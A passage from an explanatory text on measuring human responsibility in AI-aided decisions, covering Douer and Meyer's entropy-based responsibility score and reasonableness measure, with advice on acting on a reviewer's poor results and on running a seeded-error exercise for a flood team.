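Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose measuring a person's contribution to an outcome as the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's output is known. If the machine's recommendations are enough to predict every final decision, the person contributed nothing by this measure.

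They measure uncertainty as entropy, written *H*. For a decision with two possible outcomes, one of which has probability *p*:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 when the outcomes are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. If *Z* is the outcome and *Y* is the machine's output, the person's share is:

responsibility = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*Z*)

*H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about the outcome remaining after seeing the machine's output. Suppose a reviewer approves half of all applications and agrees with the machine 98 per cent of the time, whichever answer it gives. Then *H*(*Z*) is 1, and *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the entropy of a 2 per cent chance of disagreement, about 0.14, so her share is about 14 per cent. The table gives the results for other rates of agreement.

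| Agreement with the machine | Person's share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 98% | 14% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 50% | 100% |

The last row shows a weakness in the score. A reviewer who ignored the files and decided by tossing a coin would agree with the machine half the time and score 100 per cent, because her decisions would be independent of its output. One who rejected a random fifth of its answers would score 72 per cent. If the machine was right 95 per cent of the time, her random overrides would reduce accuracy to 77 per cent, since she would keep four-fifths of its correct answers and reverse a fifth of its mistakes (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2).

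A low score can be just as misleading. A reviewer might judge every case without seeing the machine's answer. If she and the machine are each right 99 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree in about 98 per cent of cases. She will then score 14 per cent, the same as someone who approves nearly everything unread. The measure captures causal responsibility, meaning what a person adds to the machine's output. It cannot establish whether she exercised judgement or deserves blame.

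Douer and Meyer found that even capable people should have a small share of the responsibility when the machine is much better than they are. In one of their calculations, a rational person's share fell below 20 per cent once the machine was more than twice as good at telling targets from other objects. The share could also be the same whether the person was in the loop or on the loop. But their model leaves out time and assumes that people use the machine's output perfectly, so it does not reflect people's tendency to do nothing.

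Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested how people compare with this ideal. Sixty students played factory inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with advice from a system that showed a red or green square. For half of the students, the rectangles were hard to tell apart. When these students had an accurate system, right 87 per cent of the time, their ideal share of responsibility was 12 per cent, but their actual share was 46 per cent. They relied too much on their own judgement and did worse than they would have by following the system. In the other conditions, students came closer to the ideal.

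An organisation should never set a target for this score, and should read it alongside accuracy. The score is most useful for comparing the same reviewers over time. If it falls from 47 to 14 per cent while the system and the cases stay the same, someone should find out why. The formula relies on stable behaviour, so learning or fatigue can distort the score. The organisation should therefore calculate it separately for each period rather than pool a whole year.

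The measure needs many decisions, so it cannot help with the flood team's single choice. For such cases, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer a separate measure of how reasonable an action was, given what the person knew at the time. They begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its systems, and whose chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign for ignoring a warning, given that many warning systems produce mostly false alarms.

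Their formula compares the expected benefit *U* of the chosen action with that of the best one available:

reasonableness = e^(*U*(chosen) − *U*(best))

The best action scores 1, and an action whose expected benefit is one unit lower scores about 0.37. The result depends heavily on the size of a unit, so an investigator would have to choose the unit before looking at the decision. In the case of the head of the flood team, the investigator would probably learn more from reading what she wrote at 2.58 than from this calculation.

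### Acting on a bad result

A poor catch rate does not show why a reviewer missed errors. If she caught 12 of 20 seeded errors, her manager should look at when she missed the other eight and test her on similar cases without AI.

If a reviewer catches nine of ten errors in the first half of her shifts but only three of ten in the second half, she is probably tired or rushed. The organisation should cut the number of cases, add breaks or rotate people between tasks. More training would not help much, because she has shown she can find the errors.

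If her misses are spread evenly but she judges 17 of 20 similar cases correctly by herself, the AI system's answer may be causing her errors. The organisation could have the system gather the records but no longer recommend a decision. The organisation should then repeat the test, since a summary of the records can also mislead her.

If she gets only 11 of 20 right by herself, she may have lost the skill or never had it. She needs retraining and regular practice without AI, and someone else should review the cases in the meantime. Mitchell and colleagues would also check that she does not benefit from approving the output, and would remove any targets that discourage careful review.

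Sometimes none of this will be enough, because the system is better at the task than any reviewer the organisation can train or afford. If the law allows, the organisation should then say openly that it has delegated the task to the system, name the person who decided to delegate it, and stop asking the reviewer to sign. It should also keep checking a random sample of results. If the system is not good enough to be trusted without a reviewer, the organisation should stop using it for that task.

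A bad result also casts doubt on decisions made since the reviewers last passed. The organisation should recheck those it can still correct, starting with the ones that could do the most harm.

The flood team handles too few floods to learn from its everyday figures, so it holds an exercise each September. The hydrologist secretly gives the tool a map that wrongly shows a closed bridge as open. For half of the exercise, the team works without the tool. If nobody notices the error until the simulated buses have left, the head could require the police officer to confirm every road before she looks at any plan, and repeat the exercise with a different error before the rain comes.
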